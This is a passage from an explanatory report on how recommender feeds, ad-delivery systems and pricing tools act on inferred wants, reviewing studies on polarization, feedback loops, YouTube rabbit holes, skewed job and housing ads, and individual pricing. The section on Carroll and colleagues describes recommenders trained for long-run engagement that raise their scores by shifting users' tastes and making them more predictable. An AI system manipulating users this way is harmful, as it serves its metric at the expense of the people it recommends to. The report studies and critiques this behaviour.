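*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether effects like these last. From September 2024 to February 2025, the researchers used a browser extension to change the feeds of people using Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. They analysed data from 9,386 people, each randomly assigned to an ordinary feed or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another also moved down insults and outrage. A third added posts that contradicted stereotypes about the political parties. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 outlets.

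Together, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because they felt less warmth towards their own party. All five estimates were reductions, but only the estimates for adding news and for promoting constructive posts while demoting outrage were statistically significant on their own.

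This was one of ten main outcomes, so a small effect at the usual 5% threshold is less convincing than it would be if the study had tested only this one. The final survey also had only 3,739 responses, though the researchers found no sign that people who left differed from those who stayed. But participants could still see ordinary feeds on their phones, which would have diluted any effect. The result seems to be reasonable evidence that feeds can change political hostility a little over several months, but it gives no reason to expect a large change.

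The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* found that the feeds it tested had no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy across political groups or support for partisan violence. However, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Adding news and contradicting stereotypes caused most of this decline. The paper suggests that news about the other side may be dispiriting, and notes that the organisers hadn't refined their feeds by testing them with users first.

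The added news did some good if less hostility benefits other people, but the people who received it liked their feeds a little less. In all five feeds, the researchers changed the ranking to serve social goals they had chosen, not to infer more accurately what each person wanted. That may be a good idea, but it addresses a different complaint from Ruth's.

The effect on time spent was also mixed. Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. These changes are small, and the organisers don't know why the platforms differed. The increase on X suggests that its feed wasn't getting as much time from desktop users as it could have, so a company may be able to make its feed less hostile without losing its audience.

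The organisers think their results differ from Meta's mainly because they tested different feeds. Showing people the newest posts first, or more posts from opponents, doesn't necessarily show them anything more constructive. An experiment on X suggests the results also differ because of what people had been seeing before the studies began.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The chronological feed experiments on Facebook and Instagram took the algorithm away from people who had been using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both removing the algorithm and introducing it. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the study's participants had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them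 to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main results come from 4,965 Americans who completed the final survey.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. Among people who had been using the algorithm, they compared those who switched it off with those who kept it on. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

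| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on engagement and on all three political topics, while switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome in the table. A small sample is unlikely to explain the difference, since about three times as many people had started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one.

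Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users somewhat more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and far fewer from news organisations. Among users whose accounts the researchers could check, 11.7% of those who had switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account by the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who had left it off. People who later turn the algorithm off will still see posts from the accounts it led them to follow.

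If the same thing happened on Facebook and Instagram, the studies could have found no effect from removing the algorithm in 2020 even if it had changed people's views years before. That makes the null results weaker evidence that feeds have no political effect, but it doesn't prove that they had one, because the platforms and their algorithms differ. The people who had chosen X's chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the survey missed. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other measured traits, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm might also react to it differently.

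The researchers also measured these effects on only one platform, during one summer. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and the researchers usually had to rely on people's own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with about two million users, which Twitter's staff ran with academics before Elon Musk bought the company. It found that the algorithm already amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

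The experiment is good evidence that a feed can change people's opinions. The objection is that people didn't ask for the change, since becoming more conservative or more liberal isn't a harm in itself. The experiment is weaker evidence that the feed gave people something they didn't want, because the researchers didn't measure whether participants wanted the conservative posts, and some may have been glad to find them.

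Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect on well-being. But both studies compared one feed with another, so they don't show whether using social media at all is good for people. According to Gauthier and colleagues, an experiment in which people stopped using Facebook in 2018 reduced their political polarization, so being on the service may matter more than the order of its posts.

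All these experiments also leave the rest of the platform unchanged. A participant may get a calmer feed, but other users still write posts to suit the usual algorithm, and her friends still share them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a simulation to estimate what would happen if everyone on X had a chronological feed. Debate became consistently less divided into separate camps, an effect that Gauthier and colleagues' measures of individual attitudes couldn't have detected. The average user also made 1.5 fewer reposts, although engagement rose in a third of the runs. The simulated users behaved as the researchers assumed they would, so these results are a reason to look for platform-wide effects, whose size is still unknown.

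## When recommendations change the behaviour they learn from

The experiments on social media feeds compare one feed with another, but a recommender also keeps learning from its users. If Ruth's app shows her more axe videos, she watches more of them, and the next version of the model learns from that viewing. Engineers call it a feedback loop when a system's output changes the behaviour it learns from next.

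People who worry about these loops often confuse three effects. Suppose Ruth likes axe restoration and pottery equally, but the app happens to show her four axe videos for every pottery video. Her log will contain mostly axe videos, although her tastes haven't changed. Her behaviour may also adapt, for example if she stops searching for pottery because the app never seems to have anything good. And her preferences may change, so that after a year of axe videos she finds pottery dull. To find out whether her tastes had changed, someone could offer her equally good videos on both subjects and see whether she still picked each about half the time.

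### Early luck in an urn

Pólya's urn is a simple mathematical model of a record that becomes lopsided by chance. In Ruth's case, the urn starts with one click for axes and one for pottery. The app picks each topic with a probability equal to its share of past clicks, and Ruth clicks on everything it shows her.

The first video is equally likely to be about either topic. If it is about axes, axes then have two of the three clicks, so the next video is about axes with probability 2/3. The chance that both of the first two videos are about axes is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are about pottery is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The outcomes remain equally likely as the number of videos grows, so after 100 videos, every possible number of axe videos from 0 to 100 has a chance of 1 in 101.

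In the long run, the share of axe videos settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Axes and pottery each have a 20% chance of ending up with more than 80% of the videos, so there is a 40% chance that one of them does. The share settles because later clicks change it less. The first click on an axe video raises that topic from 50% to 67% of the record, but if each topic already has 50 clicks, one more raises it only to 50.5%. In this example, a log with 900 axe clicks out of 1,000 reflects only what the app happened to show on the first few evenings, even though it looks like evidence of a strong taste for axes.

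An app that always showed the topic with the most clicks would do worse, since a single axe video would end her chance of seeing pottery. Deliberate exploration helps. If the app began with an even trial of ten clicks per topic, the chance that one topic would later take more than 80% of clicks would fall from 40% to about 0.3%.

Real users skip some of what they see, which gives the app better information. Suppose Ruth clicks on 60% of pottery videos and 50% of axe videos, and only clicks count. Pottery's share then rises very slowly towards 100%. The app eventually gets her favourite right but greatly exaggerates how much she prefers it.

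### Retraining on the system's own output

The urn models one user who clicks on everything. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates communities of 100 users who choose for themselves. At each step, ten new items arrive and every user picks one item. Users' tastes never change, and they know on average 98% of what an item is worth to them, but they favour items near the top of the list. The model leaves the first item's appeal unchanged and multiplies the tenth's by about 0.16, so a user picks the tenth item over the first only if it appeals to her more than six times as much.

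The researchers compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that ranked items by their true value to each user. They paired each user with the user most similar to them, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. If two users each chose ten items and five were the same, the result is 5/15, or a third.

When the recommenders learned from the data only once, paired users' choices became slightly more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations, but the difference later faded. Their choices kept growing more alike when the recommenders retrained at every step, with no matching gain in utility. The users who got the least utility tended to be those whose choices had converged most. The simulations support the conclusion that choices converge without a corresponding benefit and that some users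 lose out, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title that utility decreases. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to account for the recommender's influence raised utility and made choices less alike.

This simulation keeps users' tastes fixed, so it shows that a recommender can change what people do without changing what they like. Someone reading the log would probably conclude that the users had developed similar tastes.

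A comparison at one moment can easily miss such a loop. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, then simulated later choices while retraining the recommender at intervals. Users could end up with more varied consumption in runs where they followed more recommendations, but within each run, individual variety fell over time with every recommender tested. For example, listeners who follow many recommendations might go from 40 artists a month to 30, while those who follow few go from 30 to 20. A comparison at the end would suggest that recommendations broaden listening, although both groups have narrowed theirs.

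The recommender may not have caused all of that decline. When the simulated users choose for themselves, 40% of their options come from what is popular with everyone and another 40% from their own past choices, which could narrow their consumption too. Barlacchi and colleagues also found that following more recommendations mainly changed the level of variety, not its decline over time.

### Raising the score by changing the user

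In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) also accounted for changes in users' tastes. They focused on recommenders that companies train to maximise engagement over a long period, often with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions produce the highest total score.

A long horizon matters because a video can affect later clicks. Suppose Ruth has a 0.6 chance of clicking on a pottery video each night for ten nights. She has only a 0.5 chance of clicking on a prank video tonight, but seeing it would change her tastes and raise that chance to 0.9 on every later night. A system trained only on tonight's clicks would show pottery. But over ten nights, pottery brings in 6 clicks on average and pranks bring in 0.5 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.6, so training on the ten-night total favours pranks.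 Nobody has to intend the change in her tastes, because the score doesn't penalise it.

Making people more predictable can also raise the score. In the simulation, the chance that a user picks an item is proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how consistently she picks what she likes best. Suppose Ruth chooses between a clip worth 1 to her and a clip worth 0. She picks the better clip 73% of the time if β is 1 and 98% of the time if β is 4. The average value of her choices, which the system counts as engagement, rises from 0.73 to 0.98 even though she likes the better clip no more. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes choose more consistently than others, so a system could raise its score by moving people towards those tastes.

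For three of the simulated recommenders, the table shows how well the items people chose matched their tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Tastes used to score the items | Trained on immediate engagement | Trained on long-run engagement | Long-run training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
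| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Training a recommender to maximise long-run engagement produced the highest engagement score when judged by users' final tastes, but a score below zero when judged by their initial tastes. Training on immediate engagement also changed users' tastes, though less, so using a shorter horizon only partly solves the problem.

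The penalty in the last column works by changing what the software maximises:

score = engagement by current tastes + engagement by original tastes + engagement by tastes under random recommendations

Items that appeal only to someone whose tastes the system has changed now score lower. Carroll and colleagues call the two added standards "safe shifts", meaning changes that designers trust not to be especially harmful. With these standards added, engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. They describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it without pressure.

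To apply the penalty, a company would have to predict how people's tastes will change. The researchers trained a model to do this on 7,500 simulated histories, and it still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But they had to assume a rule linking tastes to choices, and behaviour alone can't show whether such a rule is correct. Random recommendations are also a debatable baseline for how tastes would change naturally. The penalty would also apply to a feed that helped someone discover a lasting love of opera, unless she would have found it anyway.

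Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that the incentive to shift tastes would have an effect, and they say that not every real service will have this property. In 2022 they noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Their work shows how such influence could arise, a much narrower claim than some critics' view that these systems manufacture desire itself.

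### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Evidence that the loop affects real users comes from one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, it ran a campaign of short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of its users. It stopped the boost for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed.

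Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and people kept using the app more for several weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues think the app had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. When users responded to the reminders, the model learned from those responses and kept recommending related videos.

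The platform chose the users at random, so this is strong evidence that the boost increased use. The explanation is less certain, because viewers might also have looked for the celebrities' other videos. The effect is also surprisingly large, given that only 18% of the boosted group received a reminder.

Luo and colleagues describe the change as a correction that brought the feed closer to what users wanted. Their evidence is that people watched more, but some of that viewing happened at three in the morning, which the campaign was meant to prevent. The app may well have learned which celebrities people enjoy, but the data don't establish whether the people watching at that hour were glad to be awake.

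### Who reaches extreme channels on YouTube

Public concern about feedback loops has focused on politics, and especially on YouTube. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in The New York Times that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to ever more extreme versions of whatever they were watching. Researchers call this path a rabbit hole and distinguish it from a filter bubble, in which recommendations match what someone already watches but don't necessarily become more extreme.

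Some early research supported the concern. *Systematic review*, a survey of work on YouTube's recommendations, found seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender in leading people to it. One of the six found that a viewer could get from an anti-extremism video to extremist content within two clicks, but that finding doesn't establish how many viewers do.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to log the videos 1,181 Americans watched between July and December 2020 and the recommendations beside them. About 15% watched something from an "alternative" channel, a category close to what other researchers call anti-woke, and 6% watched something from an extremist one. People who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same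 type accounted for 93% of views on alternative channels and 85% on extremist channels.

The researchers then counted rabbit holes by applying four conditions in turn.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It led to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
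| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos came from pages outside YouTube, such as other social media sites. Outside links also led to about 41% of views of ordinary videos, so subscriptions distinguish the extreme channels more clearly than outside links do.

A subscription may result from an earlier recommendation. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching on the algorithm led some people to follow conservative accounts. The strict definition of a rabbit hole would exclude anyone who had taken a similar step on YouTube before the study. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce borderline content and that the people most open to extreme videos may already have found them. The extension also missed viewing on phones.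 Chen and colleagues therefore treat their counts as a lower bound for 2020, and note that even 0.01% of visits could expose many people on a service of YouTube's size.

Studies with automated accounts also found little escalation. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon et al., 2023) measured political slant on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). As the accounts followed chains of recommendations, average slant went from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the most right-wing. Brown (2024) reports in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* that, in another study, bots that blindly followed the recommendations watched less radical content than real users went on to choose for themselves.

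### Experiments with slanted recommendations

These studies track what people watch, but recommendations might also affect what they think. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 Americans, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In the first three, participants used a site that looked like YouTube. They watched up to five videos, starting with one about gun control or the minimum wage and choosing each later one from four recommendations. Either two or three of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched, depending on the participant's group.

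The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Much of this could have come simply from which videos were offered, since picking at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points. Opinions barely changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the only significant effects on policy views were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 towards the conservative side, both in one of the minimum-wage experiments. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos, and whether the series grew more extreme or stayed the same made no detectable difference.

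The first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and the choice of opening video sometimes did shift moderates' opinions, so the null results are evidence against the idea that half an hour of slanted recommendations radicalises large numbers of people. However, the average session lasted 23 minutes, and the experiments covered only two issues. The site also didn't adapt to anyone's viewing history, so a feedback loop that builds up over weeks could not start.

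Sustained exposure to political videos can change opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports an experiment that used paid quizzes to encourage young adults to follow five video creators matched to their interests during the 2024 American election campaign. Following progressive-minded creators moved people's policy views to the left. The experiment tested the effect of creators, not of a platform's recommendations. It didn't significantly change the political mix of the other things participants saw on social media, so it gives no sign of a rabbit hole, in which watching political videos leads a platform to recommend more of them.

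Asking people about their profiles can help distinguish their real tastes from a skewed record of their behaviour. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) describes a news recommender that showed people the political interests it had inferred from their behaviour and let them adjust the results. Compared with an ordinary interface, it made people more aware of being in a filter bubble. Most ended up with less extreme news, but some ended up with more extreme news. That would make sense if some profiles had exaggerated people's tastes and others had understated them, though people may also have picked the settings they thought they ought to want.

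### Changes too slow or too rare to detect

A short experiment can miss a slow change. Suppose each session of slanted videos moved someone's views by 0.002 on the scale that Liu and colleagues used. Their experiments could not have detected so small an effect, but if it never faded, one session a week would add up to about 0.1 in a year. If the effect faded within days, it would not accumulate, and a single session can't distinguish the two cases. The six-month feed experiment by Stray and colleagues is more useful here. It found only a small change in political hostility, but it tested feeds designed to reduce hostility, not feeds that had grown steadily more slanted.

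A large change in a few people can also have little effect on the average. If one viewer in 1,000 moved by 0.5, half the length of the scale, the average would move by only 0.0005. Finding such people would take a far larger sample, or a way to identify them in advance. Liu and colleagues say their samples were already close to the largest they could recruit for such long sessions.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues, like those on social media feeds, kept the supply of content largely fixed, so they could not detect creators making more extreme videos to suit the recommendations.

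## Ads, job offers and prices based on inferred wants

Advertising systems and online shops also act on guesses about what people want, and those guesses can affect who hears about a job or a flat and how much someone pays. If a feed wrongly infers that Ruth has no interest in pottery, she can still search for it, but she is much less likely to look for a job opening she has never heard of or ask for a discount that a shop has shown only to other people.

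### How an ad reaches some people and not others

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) divides online advertising into two phases. First, the advertiser writes an ad, chooses an audience (such as all adults in one state) and sets a budget. Then the platform decides which members of that audience see the ad. Whenever one of them opens a page with room for an ad, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers whose audiences include that person.

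The highest bid doesn't necessarily win. On Meta's services, the winner is the ad with the highest total value, for which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give this formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Advertisers generally set only a budget and let Meta's software choose the bid for each person.

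Suppose an employer bids $1 a click to advertise forestry jobs to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the quality score is zero. The platform predicts that 2.1% of the men and 1.9% of the women would click, and both predictions are exactly right. The best competing ad is worth 2 cents in 19 out of 20 auctions and 1.8 cents in the other.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the job ad in each auction | 2.1 cents | 1.9 cents |
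| Auctions the ad wins | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who would click if they saw it | 21 | 19 |
| Of those, people who see it | 21 | about 1 |

Men make up 95% of the people who see the ad, although they are only slightly more likely than women to click. The platform's averages for both groups were accurate, yet about 18 of the 19 interested women never see the ad, while 979 men see it and ignore it. If Ruth is one of the 18, the platform's reliance on those averages has kept her from seeing an offer she would have wanted.

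A real platform bases its predictions on many signals, so Ruth's axe videos might help her. But only 50 women saw the ad and about one of them clicked, so the platform has very little evidence about which women are interested. This is the same exposure bias that affects feeds.

Including the women would cost this employer little. A bid of $1.06 would make the ad worth just over 2 cents in the auctions to reach them, enough to win every auction.

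### Same audience, different viewers

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to test whether ad delivery skews audiences. They first tested the effect of budget alone by running the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men for the cheapest campaigns and under 45% men for the most expensive.

That fits an explanation other researchers proposed when their ads about careers in science and technology reached more men than women. Women clicked on the ads at a higher rate than men, so the researchers suspected that stronger competition among advertisers made women more expensive to reach. If so, a group can miss an offer even when its members are more likely to want it.

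For the main test, Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each. All the ads ran for the same 24 hours, with the same budget and target audience, so competition from other advertisers should have affected them equally. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi company ads.

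The figures for sex are more reliable than those for race. Facebook doesn't report the race of an ad's viewers, so the researchers inferred it from location. They uploaded North Carolina voter records, taking white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another. If lumber jobs appealed more to people around Raleigh than around Charlotte, that regional difference would look like a racial one.

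The researchers removed this problem from their housing ads by running each one twice, swapping the races between the areas the second time. The audiences still ranged from about 51% Black for ads for cheap houses for sale to over 72% Black for ads for luxury rentals. An ad with no housing content also reached a mostly Black audience, so the evidence of skew is the difference between the housing ads, not how far their audiences were from an even split.

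Much of the skew seems to come from software that classifies the picture in an ad. Ali and colleagues made some images 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the contents. They let these ads go to any adult in the United States. The audiences were about 60% men when the hidden pictures were of stereotypically male interest, and about 45% men when they were of stereotypically female interest. Viewers couldn't see the pictures, so their reactions to them can't explain the difference.

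Ali and colleagues don't claim that every ad for lumber work is skewed like theirs, or that all skew is wrong. Few people would object if a cosmetics ad reached mostly women, but US law prohibits discrimination in ads for jobs, housing and credit. Users could delete some of the interests Facebook had inferred, but they had no control over what Ali and colleagues call "negative inferences", such as a guess that someone wouldn't want to work at a lumber yard. Neither that person nor the employer would know that Facebook had made the guess.

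### Did qualifications explain the difference?

US law allows employers to prefer people with qualifications the work requires, so a platform might defend showing a job ad mostly to men by arguing that more men are qualified. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test to rule this explanation out in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They advertised pairs of jobs that needed similar skills at companies whose workforces differed by sex. For example, Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

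The researchers ran each pair of ads three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. In all nine Facebook tests, the ad for the company or trade with more women reached a significantly more female audience. Only one of the nine LinkedIn tests showed a significant difference, and it was in the opposite direction. The LinkedIn result is less certain because some samples were small and the site hid the locations of 31% to 43% of viewers. The researchers needed those locations to infer viewers' sex.

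Employers can also ask Facebook to show an ad to as many people as possible rather than to likely applicants. When the researchers did this, the differences shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three tests for each kind of job. Asking for likely applicants may therefore add to the skew, but Facebook's own choices produced some of it.

Facebook's predictions could still have been accurate if women were more likely than men to click on the Instacart ad. But the audit shows that differences in qualifications don't explain the skew, which is what matters for the legal defence. A woman qualified to deliver pizza was less likely to see the ad for that job because of what Facebook predicted women would do.

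### Meta's settlement over housing ads

In June 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case alleging that its algorithms relied partly on legally protected characteristics, such as race, to decide who received housing ads. The case was the department's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta agreed to stop using its Special Ad Audience tool for housing ads and to build a system that would reduce disparities in who received them. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department says was the maximum under the act. According to RISMedia (2022), Meta said it had worked with the US housing department for more than a year on a new use of machine learning. The Justice Department said the agreement put Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

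Meta calls the result its Variance Reduction System. While an ad runs, the system compares the people who have seen it with the eligible audience, meaning the people who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any ad on Meta's services. It measures the gap by adding up the differences in each group's share and halving the total. If the eligible audience is half men and half women but 40% of showings go to men, the gap is (10 + 10)/2, or 10 percentage points. The system then raises or lowers bids to narrow the gap.

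Meta must keep the gap within 10 points by sex for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 showings, and by race for 81% of them. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, so its correction for race also relies on inferences about users.

Imana and colleagues published the first independent test of the system in 2025. They ran pairs of identical ads on similar audiences and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turns the system on. The ads were for things such as hair products, golf and insurance, because Meta could have rejected unlabelled housing ads. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the gap was above 10 points without the system and below 10 with it. The gap by sex was below 5 points in 15 of 18 pairs even without the system.

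The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average audience of the ads with the system on in its place. That substitution makes those ads look close to the target almost by definition, but it doesn't explain why ads for golf and hair products reached such similar audiences. The system therefore probably works by the settlement's measure.

Ads with the system on also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, fewer people in both of the groups compared saw it. The forestry example shows how reach can fall. If the software lowers the bid for men from $1 to 95 cents, the ad becomes worth slightly less than 2 cents in their auctions and wins only 50 of them. The audience is now 50 men and 50 women, but no more women see the ad than before.

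Fairness doesn't seem to require this loss. Imana and colleagues also split a budget equally among white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. In most tests, these campaigns reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money.

The settlement's targets leave other gaps. They count showings instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times gets a perfect score for sex. They also count small and large campaigns equally. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could meet the 81% target for race while exempting campaigns that together account for about 79% of all showings. They had no evidence that Meta does this.

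Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement's targets don't apply, but its effect there appears to be much weaker. Without the system, the hair-product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black. That share fell to 43% to 44% when the researchers labelled the ad as a housing ad, but only to 55% to 60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad. They compared the labels on only one ad, though they repeated the test on three audiences. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) raises the same concern about fields the system didn't yet cover, including education, insurance and healthcare.

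### Guessing what someone will pay

Companies can also try to infer a person's willingness to pay, the highest price at which she would still buy. A better guess about what Ruth wants usually helps her when it shapes her feed, but a company that can better guess how much she wants a product may charge her more for it.

Suppose a shop buys mugs for $4 each. Ruth would pay up to $10 for one, and her brother would pay up to $8. If the shop has to set one price, it does best at $8, selling two mugs for a total profit of $8. If it knows what each of them would pay, it can charge Ruth $10 and her brother $8, for a profit of $10. But if her brother would pay only $6, the best single price is $10, and he goes without. Individual prices would let him buy a mug for $6, while Ruth would still pay $10. Individual prices can therefore help people with less to spend, though a company may also raise the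 price for someone who is poor but badly needs the product.

Critics call the practice surveillance pricing when it relies on personal data. In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered eight companies to provide information about the technology behind it. In January 2025 FTC staff published research summaries, which the agency described as initial findings (FTC, 2025). The FTC said intermediaries had access to a wide range of personal data for tools that "can influence" the price someone sees. According to MLex's *Wide range of personal data used to set individualized consumer prices* (2025), the data included location, browsing history, mouse movements and items left in a shopping cart.

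Lina Khan, who then chaired the agency, went further, saying that retailers "frequently use people's personal information to set targeted, tailored prices", according to MyChesCo's *FTC Uncovers Targeted Pricing Practices in Surveillance Market Study*. But the law firm BCLP pointed out in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that the staff paper discussed only hypothetical uses, such as showing new parents more expensive baby products. Two of the five commissioners voted against releasing it. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson complained that the majority was rushing out what staff had learned from a couple of months of documents.

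The study is good evidence that companies sell tools capable of individual pricing, but much weaker evidence that any particular shopper has paid more because of them. The Trump administration later shelved the investigation, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), so the agency did not settle the question.

### Five prices for the same eggs

Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, tested actual prices with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In September 2025, 437 volunteers put the same 18 to 20 groceries into their carts on Instacart, a grocery delivery service, at the same time and for the same store. The researchers repeated this for three Safeway and two Target stores. Records from 193 people were complete enough to analyse.

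About 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Among items whose price varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and whole baskets varied by about 7%. Some shoppers also saw a bigger apparent discount for the same price. At one store, a bottle of ketchup cost everyone $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

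Groundwork Collaborative calculates that a 7% price difference could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. A household would pay that much extra only if it saw the high prices on every trip. If Instacart assigned prices at random each time, the expensive and cheap trips would partly balance out.

The test shows that shoppers saw different prices, but not that Instacart based those prices on who they were. The researchers compared prices by age, race, sex, income and, for some stores, previous use of Instacart, and found no meaningful differences. The test included fewer than 200 people across five stores, so it could have missed a small effect, and it didn't cover every kind of data a company might use. Still, the result fits Instacart's reply that it assigned shoppers to price groups at random and used no personal or demographic data.

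Random prices can still help a company infer what shoppers in general, rather than any one shopper, are willing to pay. Suppose 100 people see eggs at $3.99 and 60 buy them, while another 100 see them at $4.79 and 57 buy them. The store takes in $239 from the first group and $273 from the second, so it learns that it can charge most people more. Instacart's chief executive told investors in 2024 that its software helped identify the kinds of products for which customers were more sensitive to price.

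Instacart said that most customers saw the standard price, and that ten retailers were using the tests to learn what mattered to shoppers. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't set the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge to cover its own costs. Safeway did not respond to questions about the tests. In December 2025 Instacart announced that it would no longer support any item price tests, but maintained that the tests had never been surveillance pricing (Fortune, 2025).

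Individual pricing is more likely to appear in discounts. Instacart told the researchers that brands advertising on its service may use behavioural data to decide on discounts and promotions. Its documents describe offers aimed at new customers or at people who live near a competing store. Targeted offers can have the same effect as personal prices, because shoppers who don't get the discount pay more for the same product. But these statements describe what the system allows, and the test did not measure how often brands use it or how much prices differ as a result.

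Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) says that online shoppers are increasingly unlikely to see the same price as everyone else. These differences may have nothing to do with shoppers' personal data. To prove individual pricing, researchers would need to test prices the way the audits tested job ads, by repeatedly comparing accounts that differ in only one piece of personal data and checking whether the price changes with it.

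### Notices and bans

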